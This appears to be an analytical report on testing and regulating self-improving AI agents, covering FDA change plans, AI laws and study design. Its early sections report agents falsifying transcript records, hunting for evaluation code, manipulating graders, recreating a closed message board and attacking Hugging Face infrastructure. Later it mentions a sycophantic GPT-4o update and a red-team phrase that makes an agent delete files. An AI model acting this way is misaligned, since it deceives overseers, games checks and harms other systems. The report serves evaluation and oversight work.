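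Secrecy is therefore no substitute for keeping the grader and the original records out of the agent's reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had deliberately falsified the record of some action in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied. These cases were all small, obvious trials, and they found no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. Even so, auditors have reason to check an agent's transcript against logs kept elsewhere rather than treat it as a neutral record.

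Training may have encouraged these habits. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training then reinforced them. An improvement loop that keeps whatever scores best could also reinforce such behaviour.

The investigation has limits beyond its short time on site. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, and the data was missing some of the agents' communication. The investigators also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

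### Turning an incident into a test

A useful test starts with an accurate reconstruction of the incident. Testers who relied on the July reports might have checked only whether agents look up published answers, and so missed a model that had stopped doing this but still tried to manipulate its grader. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests retraining without parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

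The next step is to work out which conditions contributed to the misconduct. In the Hugging Face incident, likely ones include an impossible task, a large reasoning budget, a way to reach other agents and uncertainty about the grader. Testers can build harmless simulations with all four, then change one at a time. If the misconduct disappears when the agent can report that a task is impossible and stop, the lack of that option was probably part of the cause.

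The test also needs cases in which the opposite behaviour is right. A test based on the GPT-4o update could have the same user propose a sound plan and a reckless one. This would catch a model that criticises both plans as well as a sycophantic one that praises both, since neither has learned to judge plans. Likewise, an agent could avoid attacking anyone by declaring every hard task impossible, so its test should include difficult bugs that it can fix.

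Before using the test on a new version, the developer should run it on the version that caused the incident. If the old version passes, the test doesn't detect the fault, so a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fault is fixed. The developer of the bug-fixing agent already applies this rule to bugs, requiring each bug's test to fail until someone fixes the bug.

The developer will use some of the scenarios to guide the repair, so it has to keep others hidden. Holding back whole settings is better than holding back a random sample of similar scenarios. For example, the developer might train on impossible programming tasks and keep impossible research and office tasks for the audit. OpenAI built an evaluation from the incident and found that the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but that evaluation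 still uses ExploitGym. OpenAI is also training models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, so tests of that skill outside the training environments would be stronger evidence that the underlying behaviour has changed.

Checking for recurrence means looking for the behaviour, not only the route the agents used last time. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI closed one of the routes its agents had used and rebuilt the affected system, which erased their message board. By 8 July the agents had created another message board in a different way, so a regression test for the old route would have passed even though the behaviour had returned.

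## What do regulators ask for, and can their rules anchor a loop?

OpenAI decided for itself how much to publish about the Hugging Face incident. A law can limit that choice by requiring developers to report such incidents, test their models or let outsiders examine their work. But a developer can do all of this and still release a system worse than its last one.

Complying with a rule that sets a performance threshold provides different evidence from complying with a rule that requires a process. Suppose a regulator required each new version of the bug-fixing agent to fix at least as many hidden bugs as the original. A pass would be evidence about the agent. If the regulator only required the developer to run a test and publish the result, compliance would show that a result exists, but the result might be bad. Process rules are still useful because they produce evidence that a developer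 might not have collected and make a bad result harder to ignore.

### A rule for medical software that keeps changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can set performance thresholds for products that change. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests they will have to pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

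The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. In the 2024 text, FDA divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make them and whether people or software will install them.
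2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

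The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. FDA generally treats a device changed outside its plan as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer can't loosen a criterion just to let a failed update pass.

One of FDA's invented examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The reduction has to be significant, and sensitivity has to stay within an agreed margin of the original software's. If the retrained software also predicts instability before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability under the plan, because the plan contains no test for it.

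In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it must submit a new application. An improvement loop that replaced its grader partway through would break the same rule.

### What FDA asks about test data

FDA says test data should be independent of training and tuning data, and should generally come from different sites. Developers should have no access to the test data while they work on the model. If a manufacturer plans to reuse test data, FDA asks how it will avoid learning too much from the results. FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard are correlated with the device's errors, the problem λ measures for model judges.

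The manufacturer answers these questions itself, with no fixed limit on reuse like the one in REUSE, and it has some room to answer leniently. For example, it may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable after a corrupted file, but a manufacturer that looks for such causes only after failures gives itself extra chances to pass.

FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This prevents a gradual decline below the original, but small losses can still erase later gains, as in the bio-creep simulations. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must also compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the existing device's plan. But once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, that version can become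 the standard for the next device.

### An update to lung-scan software

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scans, while version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed training data.

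Version 2 had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% range −1.2 to 9.1). Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, a gain of 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7). Version 2 passed, but both ranges include zero, so the test didn't establish an improvement.

A 10-point margin is wide. With enough patients, a version with a true sensitivity of 35% could also pass, although it would detect six fewer of every 100 people with the disease. The paired results are a little more encouraging than the ranges. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable to version 2 would occur about 5% of the time.

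Imvaria had already tested version 1 on these patients. Reusing them made the comparison more precise, but the test will become less reliable if the company keeps using it for later versions. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria, and the full design of version 2 is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

The date when FDA authorised the plan is also somewhat uncertain. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the original 2024 authorisation. FDA (2025) lists a clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 7 November 2025. The date matters because the 10-point margin is most convincing if the company fixed it before seeing version 2's results.

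FDA also set an outside standard for this type of software. It explains that its original order requires a comparison with a suitable clinical control, such as clinicians who do the same task. If a manufacturer compared each version only with earlier ones, the product could improve steadily and still not help anyone.

Most manufacturers don't use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024 had one. The plans are also limited to changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out.

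### A change plan for the bug-fixing agent

No regulator authorises coding agents in this way, but the developer of the bug-fixing agent could write a similar plan and ask an outside body to hold it. The table shows what the plan might contain.

| Part of the plan | What the developer could write | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The loop may change the agent's instructions, notes and order of steps, but not its model, permissions or tests | Nobody can list edits that the agent hasn't invented yet |
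| Protocol | Test each candidate on bugs from new projects, and reject it if it may be more than two points worse than the original or the latest version | An hourly loop would wear out the test within days |
| Impact assessment | Explain how the edits could interact and what harm they could cause together | Fifty edits form 1,225 pairs |

The FDA wants specific changes, whereas this plan limits what the loop may edit. Such limits are easier to write but give less assurance. For example, adding one sentence to the agent's instructions could fix more bugs but also make the agent more willing to delete files, so the tests must cover behaviour that the edit wasn't supposed to affect.

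A narrow margin also requires a large test. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the original, and their results differ on 10% of bugs. With a margin of 10 points, as in the Fibresolve study, the candidate needs about 62 bugs to have an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. With a margin of two points, it needs about 1,550 bugs for the same chance. The developer could reserve the larger test for one release a month and let the loop use its own development tasks in between.

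The FDA faces similar difficulties with medical devices built on generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can change through their prompts, the way they retrieve information and the logic that coordinates their steps. A harness loop edits these same parts.

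Testing every possible input isn't practical, so FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages: a broad test of knowledge, safety and communication, and then evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would suit fast-changing products, but patients would bear more of the risk. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit FDA to anything.

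The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical ones. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed the definition has to be, so it's unclear whether a change as vague as "improve the agent's instructions" would qualify. The main high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

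### What developers of general-purpose AI face

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are mostly about process. As of December 2026, none of the rules in the table sets a score that a new model has to reach.

| Rule | Main duty or provision | Who checks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adversarial testing, risk assessment and reports of serious incidents; external evaluation under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
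| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | A voluntary scheme for independent assessment | Verification organisations, under a state agency | January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | A registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence | The state | Signed in 2026 |
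| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit | An independent auditor; the attorney general | Disclosure statements from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office; the attorney general | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the committee, with no legal enforcement | Signed in September 2026 |

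Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own tests. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they search properly and find no qualified evaluator. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

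The code also provides for lighter tests at trigger points during development. A company can define these points by time, computing power or stage of training. A developer could apply this to an improvement loop by testing after every 100 promotions or whenever the agent gets a new permission.

In the United States, California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and introduced transparency requirements, which StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* (2025) describes. Illinois modelled SB 315 on it. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws also apply to developers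 based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

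### What an audit in Illinois would establish

California and New York require developers to publish safety plans but have no clear way to verify that developers follow them, as the law firm Akerman pointed out before Illinois's SB 315 became law. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley (2026) sees a wider shift from asking companies to describe how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work as intended.

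The auditor must be independent and have appropriate experience (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and reports whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework. As written, this rule gives the auditor a stronger right to documents than OpenAI's assessors have under their agreements.

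Suppose the developer commits in its framework to test every major version for deception and not to release one that deceives users in more than 1% of tests. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests and kept to the limit. If the developer promises only to "consider the results of appropriate tests", it can pass the audit with almost any result.

A loop that runs once an hour completes nearly 9,000 rounds between yearly audits. An auditor can check whether the rules for promotion worked throughout the year, perhaps by sampling promotions from the logs, but can't examine every version.

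Some duties may also not apply when a developer changes only the harness. SB 315 requires a report before a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A new harness can greatly change what a system does without altering the model, so a developer might argue that it needs no report. The published framework must still address risks from models used inside the company, where an improvement loop mostly runs.

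Incident duties have gaps too. In Illinois, the 72-hour limit starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer with poor monitoring may never learn enough for the 72-hour limit to start.

SB 53's reportable incidents are mostly events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the agents' deception didn't show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. A year without reportable incidents is therefore weak evidence that a loop's products are becoming safer.

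### When compliance becomes the score

Critics of such rules can object that compliance is one more score to optimise. Suppose a regulator requires the bug-fixing agent to run tests before it submits a patch. A loop that rewards compliance could promote a harness that runs one trivial test every time. The record would show perfect compliance, but customers would get no better patches. Companies can likewise improve only their paperwork, which AI systems make easy to produce.

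A rule can fix the criteria before anyone knows the results. Suppose a new harness is no better than the old one, and the developer compares them on ten unrelated measures. Each measure has a 5% chance of showing what looks like a clear improvement by luck. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results can announce an improvement 40% of the time, compared with 5% for one who had to name the measure beforehand.

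Fixing the criterion doesn't stop the loop from learning to satisfy it, so the reply answers only part of the objection. But a regulator can publish the criterion and keep the test cases hidden. For example, the developer would know that patches must survive for 30 days, but not which customers or bugs the regulator will check. FDA's approach is supposed to work this way, with known acceptance criteria and test data that developers can't use.

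Even hidden test cases don't help if the criterion measures the wrong thing. Regulators then have to replace the criterion, so results from before and after the change can't be compared directly, as happens when a benchmark is retired.

### Developers who write their own standards

Developers influence many of these criteria. Under SB 53 and SB 315, they write the frameworks they must follow. The companies that signed the White House accord are the ones it is meant to restrain. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice, but model developers commented on the drafts and attended dedicated workshops.

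Like the Atari agents that wrote their own tests, developers may set standards that their systems already meet, even without meaning to. An independent auditor who only checks whether the developer met an easy standard doesn't solve this problem.

Developers often know most about how their systems fail, so excluding them would lose useful knowledge. FDA draws on that knowledge by letting manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria, but its reviewers decide whether the criteria are strict enough and can demand changes. If the two sides can't agree, FDA can authorise the device without the plan, and the manufacturer then has to apply again for each significant change.

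California's new laws could bring more outside judgment into AI standards. SB 813 requires verification organisations to have suitable expertise, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 adds standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors. Participation in the SB 813 scheme is voluntary, though, so developers with the weakest results have the least reason to join. A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license the verification organisations that large developers hire, DLA Piper reports.

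Regulators can check any criterion, whoever wrote it, by seeing whether it would have caught a known failure, which is also how to check a test built from an incident. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update would be a good test case for a rule about chatbots.

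## Which evidence fits which claim, and in what order should it be used?

A hidden test can show that the bug-fixing agent repairs more bugs than it did 50 rounds ago, but not that it has become better at improving itself. The developer therefore has to decide what to claim before choosing tests.

### Five claims about a loop

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that researchers make about improvement loops. The table applies them to the bug-fixing agent.

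| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final harness fixes more bugs than the first | Both harnesses on tasks that nobody used for any choice, at equal running cost, with a grader that doesn't share the development judge's errors | A higher development score or a count of promotions |
| Accumulating gains | The harness kept improving over the 50 rounds | Audit scores for several saved versions on the same tasks | An audit of the last version only |
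| Repeatable gains | A new run from the first harness would also produce a better one | Two or more complete runs, each with its own audit | Several tests of one final harness |
| Better improver | The round-50 agent improves harnesses better than the original agent did | A swap test, in which both work on the same starting harness with the same budget | A better final harness |
| Growing improver gains | The improver's advantage increases over time | Swap tests repeated over a stated period, with the total cost | Development scores that rise ever faster |

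A developer needs evidence only for the claims it makes. Many useful loops never change their improver, yet they can still produce a better product, build up gains and do so again in a second run. One claim being true also doesn't guarantee that another is. For example, ten runs might all end with a better harness even though each had bad rounds.

Two successful runs are weak evidence that a loop is reliable. A loop that improves the agent only half the time will succeed in both runs one time in four. Developers should say whether they are estimating the average gain or the chance of any gain, and run the loop enough times to estimate it. In tests of MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting faked medical images, the best result from a single run often failed to recur with other random seeds.

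A better product also doesn't show that the loop caused the improvement. The developer might have done as well by spending the same money on more attempts with the first harness. To find out, the developer needs to compare the two approaches at an equal search budget and specify how that budget is measured, since two methods can make the same number of proposals but use very different amounts of computing. Whether the loop was worth running depends on its total cost, including failed candidates and human repairs.

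### Why a better agent need not be a better improver

An agent that has made large improvements has not necessarily become good at making them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show this with an example of two systems, A and B, which both score zero. The expected gain is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, whichever improver works on them. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one gains 0.7 more, even though the two improvers are equally good.

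For the bug-fixing agent, A could be a harness with many separate faults, so that repairing one lets the agent fix only 10% of bugs. B could be an otherwise sound harness that saves every patch in the wrong folder. Neither fixes any bugs at first, but almost any improver would correct the folder and raise B's score to 80%.

Running the same loop more times may not show how much the choice of improver matters. In an ordinary run, the original improver works on the first harness and the round-50 improver works on the round-50 harness. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each harness is always paired with the same improver, the results are equally consistent with the choice of improver mattering a great deal and with it not mattering at all. To distinguish these, someone has to try an improver on a harness it wouldn't normally work on.

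### How the swap test works

A swap test gives both improvers identical copies of a starting harness and equal budgets, then audits the results on the same unused tasks. The result of one comparison can be due to luck, so the developer should repeat the test and report the average difference with its uncertainty.

The bug-fixing agent normally edits the harness it runs on, so the developer must separate the two roles by running the agent on one harness and having it edit a copy of another. The developer also has to check the later improver's notes for finished pieces of a better harness, which would give it a head start. General lessons about finding faults are part of its skill. The developers of SwarmRSI, a group of research agents, ran a comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count as a swap test, because the agents' inherited records carried parts of solutions into the new tasks.

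The result may depend on the starting harness, since a later improver could be excellent at refining a good harness but poor at fixing a bad one. The developer should therefore specify several starting harnesses in advance and report the result for each.

Many researchers instead compare a loop that may change its improver with one that keeps it fixed. This is a good way to test whether changing the improver helps over a whole run. But the two loops soon work on different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same harness.

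### Two swap tests

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on a system that improves a language model by changing its training data, harness and weights. A scheduler decides which of these to change next, and another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions after each term (a complete cycle of improvement and release). The comparison mentioned earlier was made after one term. The improver with rewritten instructions added 7.2 points, while the original added 4.9. The rewritten version did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

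This supports the claim that the rewritten improver is better for that starting system. Tan and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds but give no margin of error for the 2.3-point difference. The rewritten improver had learned from the term that produced the starting system, so it may suit that system better than others. The two improvers had equal budgets, but rewriting the improver drew on a separate budget.

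Tan and colleagues then continued both paths to a fifth term, by which time the path with rewritten improvers had gained 26.2 points and the other 20.7. They describe this as compounding. The gap did widen every term, but that only requires one path to gain slightly more each time, and the difference in gain per term fell from 2.3 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth. After the second term the two paths were also improving different systems, so the later terms weren't swap tests and can't show that the improver's advantage was growing.

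Srikanth and colleagues call their version an ignition test because they expect improvement to accelerate only if a loop discovers agents that drive it better than the agent that discovered them. They started every run from the agent that AIDE² had found by step 47, and had either that agent or the human-engineered agent that had driven the original run propose the changes. Each proposer had three runs of 50 steps, and the two ended almost level, at 0.780 and 0.782.

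The discovered agent approached its final level after about 20 steps and its rival after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to conclude that the discovered agent was faster or that either agent was better. The scores were also the private grades used to decide promotions. To compare the improvers properly, the researchers would have to test each run's final agent on outside benchmarks, as they did with the main run's agents. They say these tests and the extra runs would cost too much.

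Three runs rarely settle such a question. For example, if the gain from a loop varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the developer needs about 35 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between them at the usual 5% significance level.

### What 90 studies reported

The census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng covers papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 90 studies that apply the term to their own system, 60% evaluated the product on tasks that hadn't been used for any selection, but only 22% audited two or more runs of the whole loop. Another 73% reported a single run or didn't say how many there were. Most compared their loop with some baseline, but only 37% gave the baseline an equal budget.

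The gap is largest for claims of a better improver, which 26 studies make. Of these, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method wins in 22. But only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Three more used the same starting point without stating that the budgets were equal, seven compared changing improvers with fixed ones, and nine made other comparisons. In STOP, one of the four with matched budgets, the self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² isn't among the four because it doesn't claim a better improver.

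The AI assistant that made most of the classifications got many of them wrong. A person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers came from the AI. The third reader sided with the person in 174 of them. Of the 22 self-described recursive studies in the corrected sample, 45% evaluated on tasks that weren't used for selection and 14% audited two or more runs. The true shares are therefore probably below the 60% and 22% in the full census, although the 14% is only three studies. Of these 22 studies, 55% presented their work as broader than what they had tested, compared with 30% in the full census.

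The count of swap tests is more reliable because another coder reviewed every comparison of improvers without seeing the earlier answers, but the two sets of answers agreed on the type of comparison only 81% of the time. The census also records what papers report, not whether their claims are true, so a loop that its developers ran once may well work again.

### A plan for the bug-fixing agent

The developer can first run the tests that need few resources to remove most of the candidates, then run the more demanding tests on the few that remain. It should give customers a new harness only after a red team has tried to break it.

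| Step | Who controls it | What the loop learns | When to replace the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests, every round | The development team | Scores and full logs | When nearly every candidate passes |
| Sealed gate, at most once a day | A separate evaluation team with its own servers | Promote or reject | When it can't detect gains as small as the loop now produces, or at once after a leak |
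| New bugs, on the first of each month | An outside collector, using projects new to the loop | Nothing until after the release decision | After one use, when the bugs join the development tests |
| Red team, before release | A team that doesn't report to the head of the product | Most confirmed failures, with some held back to test the repair | When the agent gets new tools or the team misses planted flaws |
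| Outside evaluator, before release | The evaluator, which chooses its questions and publishes the answers | Whether each agreed safety claim held | When the model, tools or permissions change |
| Staged release | A release manager, with customers assigned by chance | Nothing during the trial | When the loop has learned from the outcome or the customers |
| Incident review | Someone outside the product team, with complete logs | Some reconstructed cases, with others kept hidden | After every incident, and whenever a hidden case guides a repair |

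A loop that runs once an hour produces about 720 candidates in a 30-day month. Each day, the loop uses the development tests to pick a provisional winner and sends only that version to the sealed gate. If that version fails, the loop returns to the last promoted harness.

This makes the sealed bugs last longer. Suppose the gate has 2,000 of them and follows REUSE, the promotion rule by Sun and colleagues that gets stricter with use. With 30 tests a month, the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect by the end of the month is about 4.7 points. Testing all 720 candidates would raise that to about 6.1 points. Both figures assume a 5% error level, three earlier promotions, and candidates whose results differ from the incumbent's on 10% of bugs.

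The monthly date has to be fixed because a developer who could choose the day might wait for a lucky promotion. The original harness, the last released one and the current one all attempt the same new bugs. If two harnesses' results differ on a fifth of 400 bugs, the measured gain has a margin of error of a little over four percentage points. If the developer saves each month's harness and later runs them all on one fresh set of bugs, it also learns whether the gains accumulated.

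These steps should not all depend on the same grader, because any flaw or bias in it would affect every result. The sealed gate can run the projects' tests, but maintainers should read a sample of the monthly patches without knowing which harness wrote them. The staged release measures whether the bug stays fixed.

Any change made after a failure creates a new candidate, which goes back to the gate. This applies even to a one-line repair, because a line that stops the agent from deleting files might also stop it from fixing certain bugs. The evaluation team should log every use of a test, who saw the result and what they decided. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend also recording each change to the grader, with the reason, who approved it, and the scores on a fixed set of examples before and after the change.

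The full plan is expensive, and not every developer needs all of it. If the agent only suggests patches that a programmer must approve, its mistakes are easier to catch and undo, and the developer might not need the outside evaluator. A developer whose agent can change a bank's software unattended needs every step. The plan leaves out swap tests and reruns of the loop because customers benefit from a better harness whether or not the improver has also improved. A developer who wants to claim a repeatable loop or a better improver has to run those experiments separately.

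### Benchmarks rise but customers see no difference

Suppose the new harness scores eight points higher than the old one on a public benchmark, but in the staged release customers get a lasting fix for 50% of their bugs with either harness. With 1,000 bugs in each group, the true difference could still be up to about four points in either direction.

The developer should first work out how large a gain to expect. If the benchmark represents 30% of customers' bugs and the new harness does nothing for the others, an eight-point gain on the benchmark becomes 2.4 points for customers. The trial would need about 6,800 bugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. So the flat result is consistent with the benchmark, but it doesn't support a claim that customers are better off.

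Suppose the developer runs the larger trial and the difference is still zero, with a margin of 1.7 points. This rules out the expected gain. The benchmark's tests may be too lax, which maintainers can check by reading some of the patches that passed. Or the agent may be no better at customers' bugs, which the developer can check by running both harnesses on bugs from before the trial. If the new harness does better on those, the problem may be how customers review and use the patches.

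Whatever the cause, claims about customers should rest on the customer trial. The developer can still report a gain on the benchmark, but it should stop using that benchmark to guide the loop until the tasks are more like customers' work. If the trial shows that results are no worse, the developer could release the new harness for another reason, such as a lower price, but it should then advertise the lower price and not better fixes.

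### Averages rise but the red team finds a new failure

Suppose instead that the new harness fixes 66% of the month's new bugs, compared with 60% for the old one, but the red team finds a phrase that makes the new harness delete a customer's files when it appears in a bug report. If one ordinary report in 10,000 contains that phrase, then for every 100,000 reports the new harness fixes 6,000 more bugs and deletes files ten times. A developer who combined these figures into one score would probably release the new harness.

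That would be a mistake, because an attacker can put the words in every report, and the customers who lose their files are not the ones who get the extra fixes. A failure this serious should block the release regardless of the average. But a good red team almost always finds something, so if every finding blocked a release, nothing would be released. The developer needs a short list of failures that block a release, such as destroying data, leaking passwords, attacking other systems and tampering with tests or logs. It can weigh lesser faults against the benefits.

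The next step is to test the old harness on the same report. If the old harness handles it safely, customers should keep using that harness for now. If the old harness also deletes the files, keeping it won't protect customers, and the developer should immediately restrict the agent for everyone, for example by letting it work only on a copy of the files.

The developer then puts the repaired harness through the gate again, along with the attacks that the red team held back and a new search for failures. Suppose it fixes 64% of the next month's 400 bugs, compared with 60% for the old harness. This gain is within the margin of error, so the developer can no longer be confident that the new harness is better. Part of the original gain may have depended on the freedom that made the agent dangerous.

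### Why the rule has to come before the results

In both conflicts, the decision depends on which evidence takes priority. A developer who sets the priorities after seeing the results can usually find a reason to release, and will tend to look for flaws only in the tests that went badly. OpenAI set a priority for one such conflict only after it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update, when it promised that faults in behaviour could block future releases despite good results from users.

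The developer of the bug-fixing agent could write its rule like this:

1. A confirmed failure on the list of serious ones blocks the release.
2. The new harness must fix more new bugs than the original, by more than the margin of error, and must not fall short of the last release by more than an agreed amount.
3. Only the customer trial can support a claim that customers get better results.
4. If a result is too uncertain to meet its condition, the old harness stays.
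5. The release committee may delay a release for a reason that the rule didn't foresee, but may not approve one for such a reason.

These conditions favour the old harness, which is a problem when the old harness is dangerous. The rule should therefore allow narrow repairs to go through quickly, with the full tests run afterwards. The rule will also be wrong in places. The developer can amend it, but amendments should apply only from the next release, so that the developer can't change the rule to escape an inconvenient result.

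### When no trustworthy grader exists

Suppose the loop's next task is to write proposals for redesigning software, which no test can show to be right or wrong. Tan and colleagues rank fields by how researchers can check the work. Fields checked by tests and exact answers rank highest, followed by those checked by simulations, then attempts to reproduce a published result, then laboratory procedures. Fields such as law and history rank last, where experts apply a marking scheme and there is no established right answer. Of the 55 improvement loops they counted, 53 were in the top three groups.

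Researchers working on open-ended tasks rarely have a simple grader. Of the 25 studies in the census that include such tasks, one used only human raters for its audit, four used only a model judge, 15 used a mixture, and five had no audit beyond the development tasks.

One option is to claim less. A program can check that every function named in a proposal exists and that the proposal's cost estimates add up. If proposals pass these checks more often, the developer can claim that they contain fewer errors of these kinds, but not that the designs are better.

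For the broader claim, experts could compare proposals from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. The developer should measure how often the experts agree. Two experts who chose at random would agree on half of the pairs, so if real experts agree on 52%, their preferences don't support the claim. High agreement is more useful, though it could also come from a shared taste for confident writing. The developer can also check how well the redesigned software works after a year, although few loops can be paused that long for each decision.

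Until the developer has such evidence, it should let a person approve each change, keep every change reversible, and describe the new version as different rather than better. Tan and colleagues similarly expect a person to choose the steps at first in a new field, while the routine parts run automatically. That person's judgment becomes part of the development signal, so other experts must do the audit.
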